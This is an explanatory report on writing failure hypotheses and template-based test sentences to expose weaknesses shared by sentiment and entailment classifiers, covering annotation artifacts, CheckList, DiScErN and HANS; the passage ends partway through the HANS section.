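# Writing test sentences from a failure hypothesis to find weaknesses that sentiment and entailment classifiers share

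## Sentiment and entailment classifiers, and what test accuracy misses

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Developers usually report its accuracy, the share of labelled test examples it labels correctly. A classifier can have high accuracy and still get one particular kind of sentence wrong almost every time. A tester can look for such a weakness by stating a suspected error, writing new labelled sentences that would expose it, and running several classifiers on those sentences to see whether the classifiers share it. Sentiment classification and entailment suit this method because a careful reader can usually tell which label is right.

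### The two tasks

A sentiment classifier labels a text by the opinion it expresses. The right label for "The jokes land and the ending is a delight" is *positive*. Some versions add a *neutral* label for texts that express no opinion.

An entailment classifier takes two sentences and returns the relation between them. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) explained the three relations to their crowd workers with the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." Given that caption, "There are animals outdoors" is definitely true (*entailment*), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true (*neutral*), and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is definitely false (*contradiction*).

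These labels depend on a convention about whether the two sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both describe the same sinking; otherwise the pair is neutral. Bowman and colleagues used photo captions partly because workers could safely assume that both sentences described one photo. Anyone who writes new entailment pairs has to choose a convention too.

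Researchers call entailment classification natural language inference (NLI), and call its two inputs the premise and the hypothesis. Testers also have hypotheses about where a classifier goes wrong, so this report uses the terms *premise* and *second sentence* for the inputs. A *failure hypothesis* is a statement in words of which inputs a classifier gets wrong and what wrong answer it gives. In paper titles, "hypothesis-only" means that the classifier received only the second sentence.

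### Datasets and classifiers

Four English datasets come up often. SST-2, one of the nine language-understanding tasks in *GLUE* (2018), consists of sentences from movie reviews with human judgments of their sentiment. IMDB, Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, has 25,000 whole reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. All are "highly polar", so the dataset contains few lukewarm opinions. SNLI, by Bowman and colleagues, has 570,152 sentence pairs built on photo captions. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, which has 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres, including fiction, government reports and telephone calls.

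For both SNLI and MNLI, crowd workers received a premise and wrote one second sentence for each label. Four other workers then relabelled each pair in the test sets, and the label that at least three of the five people chose became the gold label, the one taken as correct. In both datasets, all five agreed on only about 58% of the pairs they checked, so some of the answers marked wrong for a classifier are on pairs that people also disagreed about.

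The classifiers are either fine-tuned or prompted. To make a fine-tuned classifier, developers start with a small language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, that has already been trained on a large amount of general text. They add an output layer with one score per label and continue training the model on labelled examples of the task. A prompted classifier is a general language model, such as GPT or Claude, that receives the text with an instruction listing the permitted labels. The prompt may contain a few solved examples ("few-shot") or none ("zero-shot"), and the model's weights do not change.

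The small models hold up well on standard benchmarks. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares them with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded. It uses macro F1, a score that averages over the labels and stays close to accuracy when the labels are balanced. BERT scored 94.42 on SST-2 and few-shot Claude scored 94.41, but a million requests cost about $8 with BERT and about $600 with Claude. Claude led on the longer IMDB reviews, with 96.48 against 94.84 for RoBERTa, the best of the small models. A gain of one or two points may not justify the extra cost for a firm that labels millions of texts a day.

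Download counts suggest that many developers reason this way. In October 2025, a community article published by Hugging Face (2025), a site that hosts open models, reported that text encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa accounted for over 45% of downloads from the fifty most downloaded publishers. Decoders, the design behind chat models, accounted for 9.5%. The popular models include sentiment classifiers for social media and financial news and an entailment classifier trained partly on MNLI. However, these figures are weak evidence of how often developers choose encoders over general models for classification, because they don't count companies that pay for a general model through its maker's own service.

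One recent use shows what is at stake. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) sorted app-store reviews with a RoBERTa model *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026)

 describes as trained on tweets, not on app reviews. The authors preferred it to an older word-list method partly because they expected it to cope better with negation and sarcasm, and they checked labels by hand because of the mismatch. A benchmark score cannot tell them whether the expectation holds for the reviews in front of them.

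Switching between fine-tuned and zero-shot classifiers does not remove every error either. *Sentiment analysis for software engineering* (2026) compared the two kinds on seven datasets of programmers' comments and app reviews. The fine-tuned models made fewer errors than every zero-shot model on four of the seven, but both kinds misclassified the same 19 texts. In some of the errors the paper describes, models marked neutral sentences as positive or negative because the sentences contained an emotional word.

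### How a good score can hide a weakness

Rarity is one reason. Suppose that a share *r* of the test examples has some feature, that the classifier's accuracy is *b* on those examples and *a* on the rest. Its overall accuracy is then

(1 − *r*) × *a* + *r* × *b*.

With *r* at 1%, *a* at 95% and *b* at zero, the total is 94.05%, so the classifier loses less than one point of accuracy even though it fails on every example with the feature. Williams and colleagues made a similar complaint about SNLI, that photo captions so seldom involve time, belief or possibility that a model's handling of them hardly affects its score. A retracted opinion involves both time and belief, and one sentiment model with 92.4% accuracy on its benchmark fails on sentences that contain one.

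Some inputs never appear in the test set. The model card for Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, a small sentiment classifier, reports 91.3% accuracy. It also warns that the probability of a positive label for "This film was filmed in COUNTRY" changes radically with the country, even though the sentence expresses no opinion whichever country is named.

The other reason is how researchers make test sets. They usually collect one body of examples and set part of it aside for testing, so the same habits shape the training and test examples. If a surface feature tends to occur with a label, a classifier can use that feature, called a *shortcut*, instead of the meaning and score as well on the test set as if it understood the text. Bowman and colleagues kept each caption in only one part of SNLI, which guards against memorised captions but not against habits that thousands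 of workers share. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, a survey of 69 papers, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) therefore judged test data from the same distribution as the training data unsuitable for revealing shortcuts.

### Predicting entailment without the premise

An entailment label describes how a second sentence relates to a first, called the premise. For each premise, workers wrote one second sentence per label. A classifier that receives only the second sentence should therefore do little better than guessing, which is right about a third of the time.

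In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and adjacent word pairs, on second sentences alone. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) did the same with a neural network in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and the last column shows the best of three models that Gururangan and colleagues trained on both sentences. Poliak and colleagues' MNLI figures are for the development set because the test labels were not public.

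| Dataset | Always the most common label | Second sentence only, Gururangan and colleagues | Second sentence only, Poliak and colleagues | Both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 86.5 |
| MNLI, genres also in the training set | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 | 77.0 |
| MNLI, other genres | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 |

A program that never receives the premise correctly classifies two thirds of SNLI. Williams and colleagues kept five genres out of MNLI's training set so that researchers could test models on unfamiliar text, but the fastText classifier's accuracy falls by less than two points on those genres (bottom row). The texts differ, but the workers wrote their second sentences under much the same instructions.

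Gururangan and colleagues traced the clues, which they named *annotation artifacts*, to the ways in which workers save effort. To find telling words they computed the pointwise mutual information of each word and label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ].

The value is zero when a word and a label occur together as often as expected by chance, and it rises as the word becomes more typical of the label. *Nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing* are typical of contradictions, since the quickest way to contradict a caption is to negate it. *Sleeping* is too, because it rules out almost any other activity. General words such as *animal* and *outdoors* are typical of entailments, and both ideas appear in the example in the workers' instructions. Neutral sentences often add a purpose, such as "to catch a stick" in the same example. Sentence length is also a clue to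 the label. Half of the SNLI second sentences with twelve or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. No single word occurs very often, so removing any one of them would leave most of the clues in place.

Second sentences generated from templates or by language models can also give away the label. Poliak and colleagues tested a classifier that saw only the second sentence on ten datasets, and it clearly beat always guessing the most common label on six. One of the six was built from templates, sentence frames that a program fills in. On that dataset, the classifier reached 86.6% accuracy, compared with 65.4% for the most common label and 80.6% for the best published system that used both sentences. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in second sentences written by several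 language models. A classifier trained on one model's sentences did better on another model's than on SNLI. The models may well share writing habits, which matters to anyone who has a language model write test sentences.

Dataset builders now check for clues in the second sentence themselves, by testing models without the premise. For *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, two language models with 27 billion parameters had F1 scores between 21 and 29 in this test, below the 33.3 expected from random guessing. This is good evidence that the dataset lacks familiar clues, such as *not* signalling contradiction, but weaker evidence that it lacks clues peculiar to itself, which a classifier would have to learn by training on it. Schlegel and colleagues add that a dataset may still contain clues even if a trained classifier does no better than chance.

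A shortcut can exist without ordinary entailment classifiers using it, so Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into "easy" pairs, which fastText had labelled correctly without the premise, and "hard" pairs, which it had not. Their best model on SNLI scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on the artifacts. The gap is consistent with that conclusion, but the hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons, such as more debatable labels. The split also doesn't show which clue misled the model on a given pair.

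New sentences can test whether a classifier treats *not* as a sign of contradiction. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "The dogs are not asleep", but a classifier using this shortcut would label the pair a contradiction. If a classifier makes that error but correctly labels "The dogs are awake" as entailment, the negation is the likely cause. A few hundred such pairs can show whether the error is consistent.

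### The procedure in five steps

1. **State the failure hypothesis.** The tester writes down which inputs the classifier gets wrong and which wrong label it returns. For example: when a writer reports an old opinion and withdraws it, a sentiment classifier returns the label of the old opinion.

2. **Write the items.** A *test item* is a new sentence, or sentence pair, together with its gold label. "I used to think the food here was wonderful, but I don't any more" is a test item with the label *negative*. The tester also writes *control items*, which match the test items but lack the suspected feature. Both can come from templates or from a *generator*, a language model that writes or edits sentences on request.

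3. **Check the labels and edits.** People, or a second language model acting as a *judge model*, confirm each gold label. Where the tester has made one item by changing another, they also confirm that a *label-preserving edit* left the correct label alone or that a *label-changing edit* altered it as intended.

4. **Test the source model.** This is the classifier that prompted the suspicion. The tester compares its *failure rate*, the share of items on which its answer differs from the gold label, between test items and control items.

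5. **Test the target models.** These are other classifiers that may have the same weakness. If the very sentences that fooled the source model also fool a target model, the result is *item transfer*. *Hypothesis transfer* asks for more: the tester writes fresh sentences from the failure hypothesis, without selecting them by any model's errors, and the target model must fail on them more often than on the control items.

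## What makes a failure hypothesis testable

A failure hypothesis determines which sentences the tester writes and which results count against it. It needs a condition on the input that is clear enough for two people to sort the same sentences the same way. It also has to predict which wrong answer the classifier will give, because a classifier can get a sentence wrong for unrelated reasons. The tester has to specify which classifiers, language and kinds of text the hypothesis applies to. Finally, there must be a possible result that would refute the hypothesis, and the tester should choose that result before running any tests.

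One way to do this is to set a minimum gap. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, asked people to describe the photos in which a model failed to detect an object. They counted a description as correct only if

accuracy on all photos of the object − accuracy on photos that fit the description > τ,

with τ at 20 percentage points. A tester who writes new sentences can use control items in place of the full collection:

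failure rate on test items − failure rate on control items > τ.

The right τ depends on how much harm the errors would do. A tester who picks it after seeing the results can make almost any hypothesis pass.

### First example: a retracted opinion

A first version might be "The classifier gets confused when people change their minds." Nobody could test this. "I changed my mind about staying in, and the film was great" mentions a change of mind but withdraws no opinion, and "confused" fits any wrong answer. A sharper version is:

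> When a sentence reports an opinion and makes clear that the writer no longer holds it, a sentiment classifier returns the label of the old opinion.

Even this condition leaves some cases unclear. "My wife used to love this place, but she doesn't any more" reports someone else's opinion, so it falls outside the condition. So does "The food used to be wonderful, but it isn't any more", because the food has changed and the writer still thinks the old food was wonderful. Careful people could easily disagree about such cases, so the tester should write down a few rulings.

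An error supports a hypothesis only if it is the error the hypothesis predicts. If the hypothesis is that a classifier returns the old opinion after the writer has withdrawn it, then answering *neutral* to "I used to think the food here was wonderful, but I don't any more" is wrong but doesn't support the hypothesis. If the classifier has only two labels, every error on such a sentence returns the old opinion, so a classifier that answered *positive* to everything would seem to confirm the hypothesis on withdrawn praise.

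The tester can catch this with a control item such as "I used to think the food here was awful, and I still do", which that classifier would also get wrong. Withdrawn criticism also helps, as in "I used to think the food here was awful, but now I think it's excellent." The sentence has to state the new opinion because someone who no longer thinks the food is awful may merely find it tolerable. Some of the withdrawn praise should also state the new opinion so that the comparison is fair.

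### Second example: word overlap

"The classifier relies too much on word overlap" leaves open how much overlap matters and what the classifier answers. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, gave a precise version, the *lexical overlap heuristic*: a classifier assumes that a premise entails any second sentence built from the premise's words. As a failure hypothesis:

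> When every word of the second sentence occurs in the premise, but the premise does not entail it, an entailment classifier answers *entailment*.

The premise "The actor was paid by the judge" contains every word of the second sentence, "The actor paid the judge", but does not entail it, because the judge did the paying. A control item could replace one word of the second sentence, as in "The performer paid the judge". If the classifier also labels that pair *entailment*, it may simply be misreading the passive.

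A classifier that uses the heuristic also gets many pairs right, since "The judge was paid by the actor" does entail "The actor paid the judge". McCoy and colleagues therefore tested four classifiers trained on MNLI on pairs where the heuristic gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one. All four were almost always right when the correct answer was *entailment*. When the correct answer was not *entailment*, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, while guessing would give 50%. The researchers merged *neutral* and *contradiction* into one label because people could defend either one. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge.

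By their count, MNLI's training set has 261 pairs that contradict the heuristic, but 133 of them have a negation in the premise only, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". A classifier could learn to answer *contradiction* to those and *entailment* to all other overlapping pairs. This suggests limiting the hypothesis to premises without a negation, because a tester who mixed the two kinds would underestimate the weakness.

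| Part | Retracted opinion | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The writer reports a former opinion and makes clear that they have given it up | Every word of the second sentence occurs in the premise, which does not entail it |
| Predicted wrong answer | The label of the old opinion | *Entailment* |
| Scope | Single English sentences; classifiers trained on reviews | English pairs with no negation in the premise; classifiers trained on SNLI or MNLI |
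| Refuting result | Failure rate exceeds the rate on sentences where the writer keeps the opinion by τ or less | Failure rate exceeds the rate on pairs with one word replaced by τ or less |

The table describes each weakness as a matter of degree because classifiers rarely follow such a rule without exception. For example, BERT correctly classified 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but none of the pairs that only swapped subject and object.

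### Error lists, clusters and causes

A list of errors is only a starting point for a hypothesis. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) distinguishes systematic errors, which share a cause, from random ones, such as those caused by novel misspellings. A list usually contains both. It also leaves out the inputs the classifier got right, and that omission can mislead even experts.

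*Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from question answering. The model BiDAF answers a question by picking out words from a passage. Four of the ten experts in the user study suspected that it recognises which type of answer a question needs, such as a person, but picks the wrong item of that type. The errors seemed to support this, since in 192 of them (5.7%) BiDAF had chosen a wrong name, date or other item of the right type. But the presence of such distractors hardly predicted failure. When Wu and colleagues counted the correct answers too, BiDAF was right 79% of the time when the passage contained a distractor, and 80% of the time on all questions with answers of these types.

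They could still contribute to individual errors. When the researchers replaced the wrongly chosen words with a meaningless symbol, BiDAF's answer became correct in 48% of the 192 cases. So a feature can help cause some errors even if the model does not do badly overall on inputs that have it. A failure hypothesis is about the whole group, so the tester has to check it on every input that meets the condition. *TACRED Revisited* (2020) applies the same check to models that identify the relation between two names in a sentence.

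Clusters of hard examples are closer to a hypothesis, but a description that fits a cluster may still be wrong about the model. Johnson and colleagues showed 15 people groups of photos, some chosen by clustering algorithms that look for similar images with many errors. Of the 136 descriptions that the researchers could check on further photos, 51% were correct. For the algorithms' clusters, 61% of descriptions were correct, and the figure was about the same (60%) for those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos shown. This is probably because the algorithms favour errors, so a cluster can collect the few failures from a large group of photos that the model usually handles well. People also interpreted the same cluster differently. Three people saw each cluster, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the clusters.

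Other tools sort wrong answers by the kind of mistake. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), a language model finds the first major error in an answer and gives it a short title. To write new sentences from such a title, a tester must first work out which inputs lead to the mistake.

A failure hypothesis also doesn't identify the cause of a weakness. McCoy and colleagues point out that their classifiers' errors could come from the models' design, too few counterexamples in MNLI, or both.

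### Where hypotheses come from

Many failure hypotheses begin with someone reading errors. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a developer who finds that a classifier has marked a few harmless comments about Muslims as toxic, and suspects that it does this often. The developer then needs more examples, because the comments that prompted the suspicion cannot also confirm it. Programs can do some of the reading. *Towards Automated Error Analysis* (2022) presents a method that learns simple rules describing a system's errors, partly because people tend to blame features that also appear in the cases the system gets right. In *SAGE* (2026), a system for improving prompts, one AI agent proposes error patterns with counts and a predicted fix, and another checks the evidence for them. Language models can also propose hypotheses by generalising from known errors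 or extrapolating to untested ones.

Other hypotheses start from the training data. McCoy and colleagues had a reason to suspect word overlap because 2,158 pairs in MNLI's training set support the heuristic, against the 261 that contradict it. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, automated the search for such regularities. Their system compares two collections of text and looks for a short description that fits one better than the other. GPT-3, the *proposer*, reads five samples from each collection and completes a sentence about how they differ. The system repeats this with other samples until it has 60 candidates. A second model, the *verifier*, then compares random pairs of texts, *x*₁ from one collection and *x*₀ from the other. If *h*(*x*₁, *x*₀) is 1 when *x*₁ fits the description better and 0 when *x*₀ does,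 the candidate's score is

CA = average of *h*(*x*₁, *x*₀) over the pairs.

A useless description scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The system estimates the score from 400 pairs, so a description that fits the five samples but not the rest of the collection ranks lower.

The researchers tested the system on 54 classification datasets, checking whether any of its top five descriptions came close to one written by a person. A 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 produced such a description for 7% of the datasets on its own, and for 61% after fine-tuning and with the verifier. The largest version reached 76%.

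When Zhong and colleagues gave the system MNLI's entailed and contradicting second sentences, it returned "contains a negative statement", the clue that Gururangan and colleagues had found by counting words. In a collection of text messages, it found that spam had more hyperlinks. Neither finding is a failure hypothesis yet, because a classifier may not use every clue in its training data. The researchers therefore ran ten of their own work messages containing links through a spam classifier with 99% accuracy. It marked all ten as spam, but none after they removed the links. Ten messages of one kind can't give a reliable failure rate, but they show that the classifier used links as a clue.

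### DiScErN: refining a description automatically

*DiScErN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) describes in words the groups of examples on which a classifier makes more errors than usual. The system converts each example in a validation set (labelled data kept out of training) into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then clusters examples with similar embeddings and keeps the clusters on which the classifier's error rate is above its overall rate. A language model called the *explainer* (GPT-3.5 Turbo) writes a description of each remaining cluster.

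The first description is often too broad, so another language model, the *evaluator* (Mixtral), checks whether it fits examples inside and outside the cluster. The explainer uses these judgments to revise the description. The process stops when the description fits more than 80% of the examples in the cluster and less than 20% of those outside it, or after five rounds.

These limits are loose when a cluster is small. If 20 of 1,000 examples belong to the cluster, a description that covers 17 of them and 195 of the other 980 would pass, although only 8% of the examples it covers come from the cluster. The loop also doesn't test whether the classifier fails on new texts that fit the description, or predict which wrong label the classifier will give. Its output is a candidate for the condition in a failure hypothesis, and a tester has to supply the rest of the hypothesis.

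Menon and Srivastava judged the descriptions mainly by how well they helped repair classifiers. They had a language model write new training examples from each description, then retrained the classifier with them. For comparison, they also generated examples from the clusters' texts alone and from the explainer's first description. The table gives the percentage accuracy of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

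| Dataset and number of added examples | Before | No description | First description | Refined description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (types of question), 1,000 | 58.48 | 78.04 | 78.98 | 79.21 |
| AG News (news topics), 1,000 | 75.80 | 80.68 | 80.96 | 83.44 |
| Covid tweets (sentiment), 500 | 47.68 | 51.07 | 51.12 | 51.55 |
| Covid tweets (sentiment), 1,000 | 47.68 | 48.08 | 48.60 | 49.06 |

Most of the improvement comes from simply adding examples. The refined description gives a clear advantage only on AG News. On the sentiment dataset, it adds half a point to one point over using no description, about as much as results vary between training runs. Doubling the number of new examples there made every method worse. In the Covid clusters, the median error rate fell from 72.73% to 27.78% with the refined description and to 30.95% with no description. The researchers measured accuracy on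 the same validation set that supplied the clusters, so the gains may be smaller on new data.

The loop was less useful with a better explainer. With GPT-4 Turbo, refining the first description raised the result on AG News from 86.44% to 86.85% but lowered it on TREC from 81.12% to 79.62%. Current models are much stronger than either explainer, so a tester may gain more from running the classifier on new sentences than from refining the wording of a description.

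The user study tests more directly whether people can apply a description. Twenty-four crowd workers saw either a description of an error-prone cluster or examples from it, then judged whether new texts belonged to the same cluster. Those with descriptions were right 79.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those with examples. Both groups took about the same time, 177 seconds with descriptions and 185 with examples. This suggests that descriptions convey a condition better than examples do, though workers with descriptions still misjudged about one text in five.

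### Teaching people failure patterns

A description can also be accurate and still lead people astray. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) studied whether people can learn when not to rely on a language model. They measured the value of a failure pattern with two quantities:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern / all errors

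error ratio = errors that fit the pattern / correct answers that fit the pattern.

A pattern such as "complex problem solving" might cover many errors but also many correct answers, giving it high coverage but a low error ratio. The researchers looked for groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning the model gets at least one question in three wrong. They found such groups among the subjects of an exam benchmark and the topics of a school mathematics dataset, then tested whether automatic methods could rediscover them.

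A judge model scored how well the generated patterns matched the known ones, from 1 to 5. Giving GPT-4o all the errors and asking what they had in common scored between 2.86 and 4.47, depending on the model and dataset. A method based on later work by Zhong and colleagues, which contrasts errors with correct answers, scored lower in six of the seven settings when neither method saw the models' reasoning. The score did not penalise a method for also proposing false patterns, so this result doesn't show that correct answers are useless.

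In the user study, 20 people decided whether they would rely on GPT-3.5 Turbo for each of a set of exam questions. They then learned descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen became better at anticipating its errors. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice.

The most useful result for a tester is that people got worse on some subjects. Their accuracy fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues found that participants seemed to have matched these questions to descriptions that did not clearly apply, whereas the descriptions named nearly all the subjects on which people improved. A tester can reduce such mismatches by asking two people to sort a few dozen sentences by the condition alone, before anyone sees the classifier's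 answers.

### Worded descriptions and formal rules

People can interpret the same ordinary words differently. When Wu and colleagues gave experts a published description of an error type and asked them to reproduce the group, the results ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors. Their remedy was a query language in which "long questions" becomes "questions longer than 20 tokens" (a token is a word or a punctuation mark), so everyone who runs the query gets the same group. But users have to learn the language and know enough about the model to ask relevant questions, as *iSEA* (2022) points out.

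A formal rule works only for features that a program can detect. For the toxicity classifier, a search for "muslim" or "islam" misses comments that refer to Muslims by mentioning Saudi Arabia or Turkey. Yang and colleagues judged that 32 of the 41 tests in CheckList, a well-known collection of template tests, would be hard to express as a program that selects sentences from existing data. They instead have a language model apply a condition stated in words. This finds more of the relevant sentences, but the selection then depends on how the model applies the wording.

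Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Testing Linguistic Capabilities of NLP Models*, tried to make CheckList's descriptions formal. Each of their specifications starts with conditions that a program can check, such as

{ *s* | *s* ∈ *U* and *s*.length < 10 },

the sentences in a labelled collection *U* with fewer than ten words. Since a program can't check meaning without relying on another language model, further rules create it by joining or replacing pieces of text. UNMASK, another system, also states its hypotheses as executable rules.

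One specification covers opinions the speaker has changed, a case CheckList describes as "Sentiment changes over time, present should prevail". The program takes a film-review sentence of fewer than 20 words and puts a past attitude before it and a present one after it. One generated sentence begins "I used to disagree with saying that", continues with an insult to a film, and ends "although now I like it". The rule labels this *positive*, but a reader could take "it" to mean the insult, which would make the sentence negative. When people rated 384 sentences from the sentiment specifications, their labels matched the program's 86.2% of the time. People still have to check that the sentences produced by formal rules mean what the tester intended.

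The choice of test sentences can greatly change the measured failure rate. A RoBERTa classifier failed on 10.36% of CheckList's own sentences about changed opinions, and on 49.79% of those that Lee and colleagues generated for the same description. Some of the difference may come from awkward sentences and wrong labels, so neither figure is the classifier's general failure rate on changed opinions.

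For the word-overlap hypothesis, a tester can combine the two approaches by having a program check that every word of the second sentence occurs in the premise and having people decide whether the premise entails that sentence. The retracted-opinion hypothesis relies more on a condition stated in words. A search for "used to" followed by "but" would miss "I've gone off this place" and would wrongly include "I used to live nearby, but I still love the food". The worded condition and its rulings therefore have to remain the definition, though the search can quickly find some of the sentences.

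## Writing test sentences from templates

A template is a sentence with gaps, plus a list of words for each gap. A program fills the gaps with every combination of words, so a tester can write a few lines and get hundreds of test items. The tester chooses the gold label once for each template, and that label applies to every sentence made from it.

### Templates for the two examples

For the retracted opinion, a tester could write three lists:

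- THING: food, service, coffee, wine, music, décor
- PRAISE: wonderful, excellent, superb, delightful, great
- CRITICISM: awful, terrible, dreadful, horrible, appalling

| Template | Gold label | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| I used to think the THING here was PRAISE, but I don't any more. | Negative | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| I used to think the THING here was PRAISE, but now I think it's CRITICISM. | Negative | 6 × 5 × 5 = 150 |
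| I used to think the THING here was CRITICISM, but now I think it's PRAISE. | Positive | 6 × 5 × 5 = 150 |
| I used to think the THING here was PRAISE, and I still do. (control) | Positive | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| I used to think the THING here was CRITICISM, and I still do. (control) | Negative | 6 × 5 = 30 |

Five templates and sixteen words give 390 sentences. The tester should record a separate failure rate for each template, because a classifier could easily pass one and fail another. For example, a classifier that labels a sentence by its last opinion word gets "but now I think it's awful" right and "but I don't any more" wrong.

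To test for reliance on word overlap, the premise could be "The NOUN1 was VERB by the NOUN2" and the second sentence "The NOUN1 VERB the NOUN2". The gold label is *not entailment*. Ten occupations and eight verbs give 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 pairs, since the two nouns must differ. Swapping the nouns in the second sentence gives another 720 pairs, which use the same words but have the label *entailment*.

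The verbs need to be chosen carefully, because one bad verb spoils 90 of the 720 pairs. *Saw* doesn't work because the premise would need *seen*, so the second sentence would contain a word that isn't in the premise. *Met* makes the label wrong, because if the judge met the actor, the actor also met the judge.

### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language classifiers with templates and edits. The tester works through a list of abilities, such as handling negation or the order of events, and tries to write three types of test for each. The tool helps the tester fill the word lists used in the templates. If the tester hides the verb in "I really enjoyed the flight", a language model suggests *enjoyed*, *liked*, *loved* and *regret*, and the tester sorts these into positive, negative and neutral words.

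A *minimum functionality test* consists of simple sentences with a fixed expected answer. A template that combines a negation, a positive verb and a thing produces sentences such as "I didn't love the food", which should be classified as negative. Google's sentiment service got 76.4% of these sentences wrong.

An *invariance test* edits a text in a way that shouldn't change its label. For example, one tweet asks an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba, and replacing *Cuba* with *Canada* shouldn't affect the tweet's sentiment. Replacing place names changed Google's sentiment prediction in 20.8% of cases.

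A *directional expectation test* makes an edit that should move the answer in a stated direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline shouldn't make its sentiment score more positive. When negative phrases like this one were added, Google's score became more positive in 34.6% of cases.

Invariance and directional tests don't need gold labels, because the tester compares the classifier's answers before and after the edit. Ribeiro and colleagues could therefore run them on real, unlabelled tweets. They ignored changes of 0.1 or less in the classifier's score. However, a classifier that gives the same wrong answer twice passes an invariance test, so a tester still needs some items with gold labels.

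In November 2019 the researchers tested services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, as well as BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SST-2, which had 92.7% and 94.8% accuracy on that benchmark. The table gives failure rates in per cent on some of the minimum functionality tests.

| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I used to hate this airline, although now I like it. | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
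| I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't. | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| The food is not poor. | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great. | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional. | 45.4 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 38.8 | 30.0 |
| That is a private aircraft. | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |

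The top row tests the retracted-opinion hypothesis, and all five classifiers show some weakness. The second row is similar, except that the writer withdraws an expectation and uses no word for the new opinion. Four of the five classifiers do far worse on this row. They may pass many of the top row's sentences only because those sentences include a word for the current opinion.

The bottom row is different because SST-2 has no neutral label. BERT and RoBERTa never learned to return one, so the researchers had to count middling scores as neutral. The two research models did better than the commercial services on almost all the tests that don't depend on neutral answers, even though the models were trained on film reviews and the companies recommended their services for social media.

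Ordinary test data would not have exposed these failures. About 18% of SST-2's validation sentences contain a negation, and BERT labelled 91.5% of those correctly and RoBERTa 93.9%.

Ribeiro and colleagues also studied whether CheckList helps other people find errors. The team behind Microsoft's service had already tested the service on public benchmarks and on the team's own sets of difficult sentences. In a CheckList session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests and ran about 20. The tests covered hashtags such as "#IHateYou" and implied criticism such as "I wish it was good". The team found many errors it hadn't known about.

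In the second study, 18 people spent two hours testing a BERT model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. The six who worked without guidance found an average of 2.2 errors they considered worth investigating. The six who had CheckList's list of abilities found 5.5, and the six who also had templates found 6.2. Templates raised the number of items per test from 5 to 198, but most of the extra errors came with the list of abilities. The groups were small, so how much templates add is uncertain, but the results suggest that choosing well what to test matters more than the number of items.

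### HANS

McCoy and colleagues built the HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) test set to test the word-overlap heuristic and two narrower ones. The table shows what a premise entails under each heuristic, with one sentence pair for which the heuristic gives the right answer and one for which it gives the wrong answer.

| Heuristic | What the premise supposedly entails | Heuristic is right | Heuristic is wrong |
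|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | Any complete unit of its grammar, such as a clause | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

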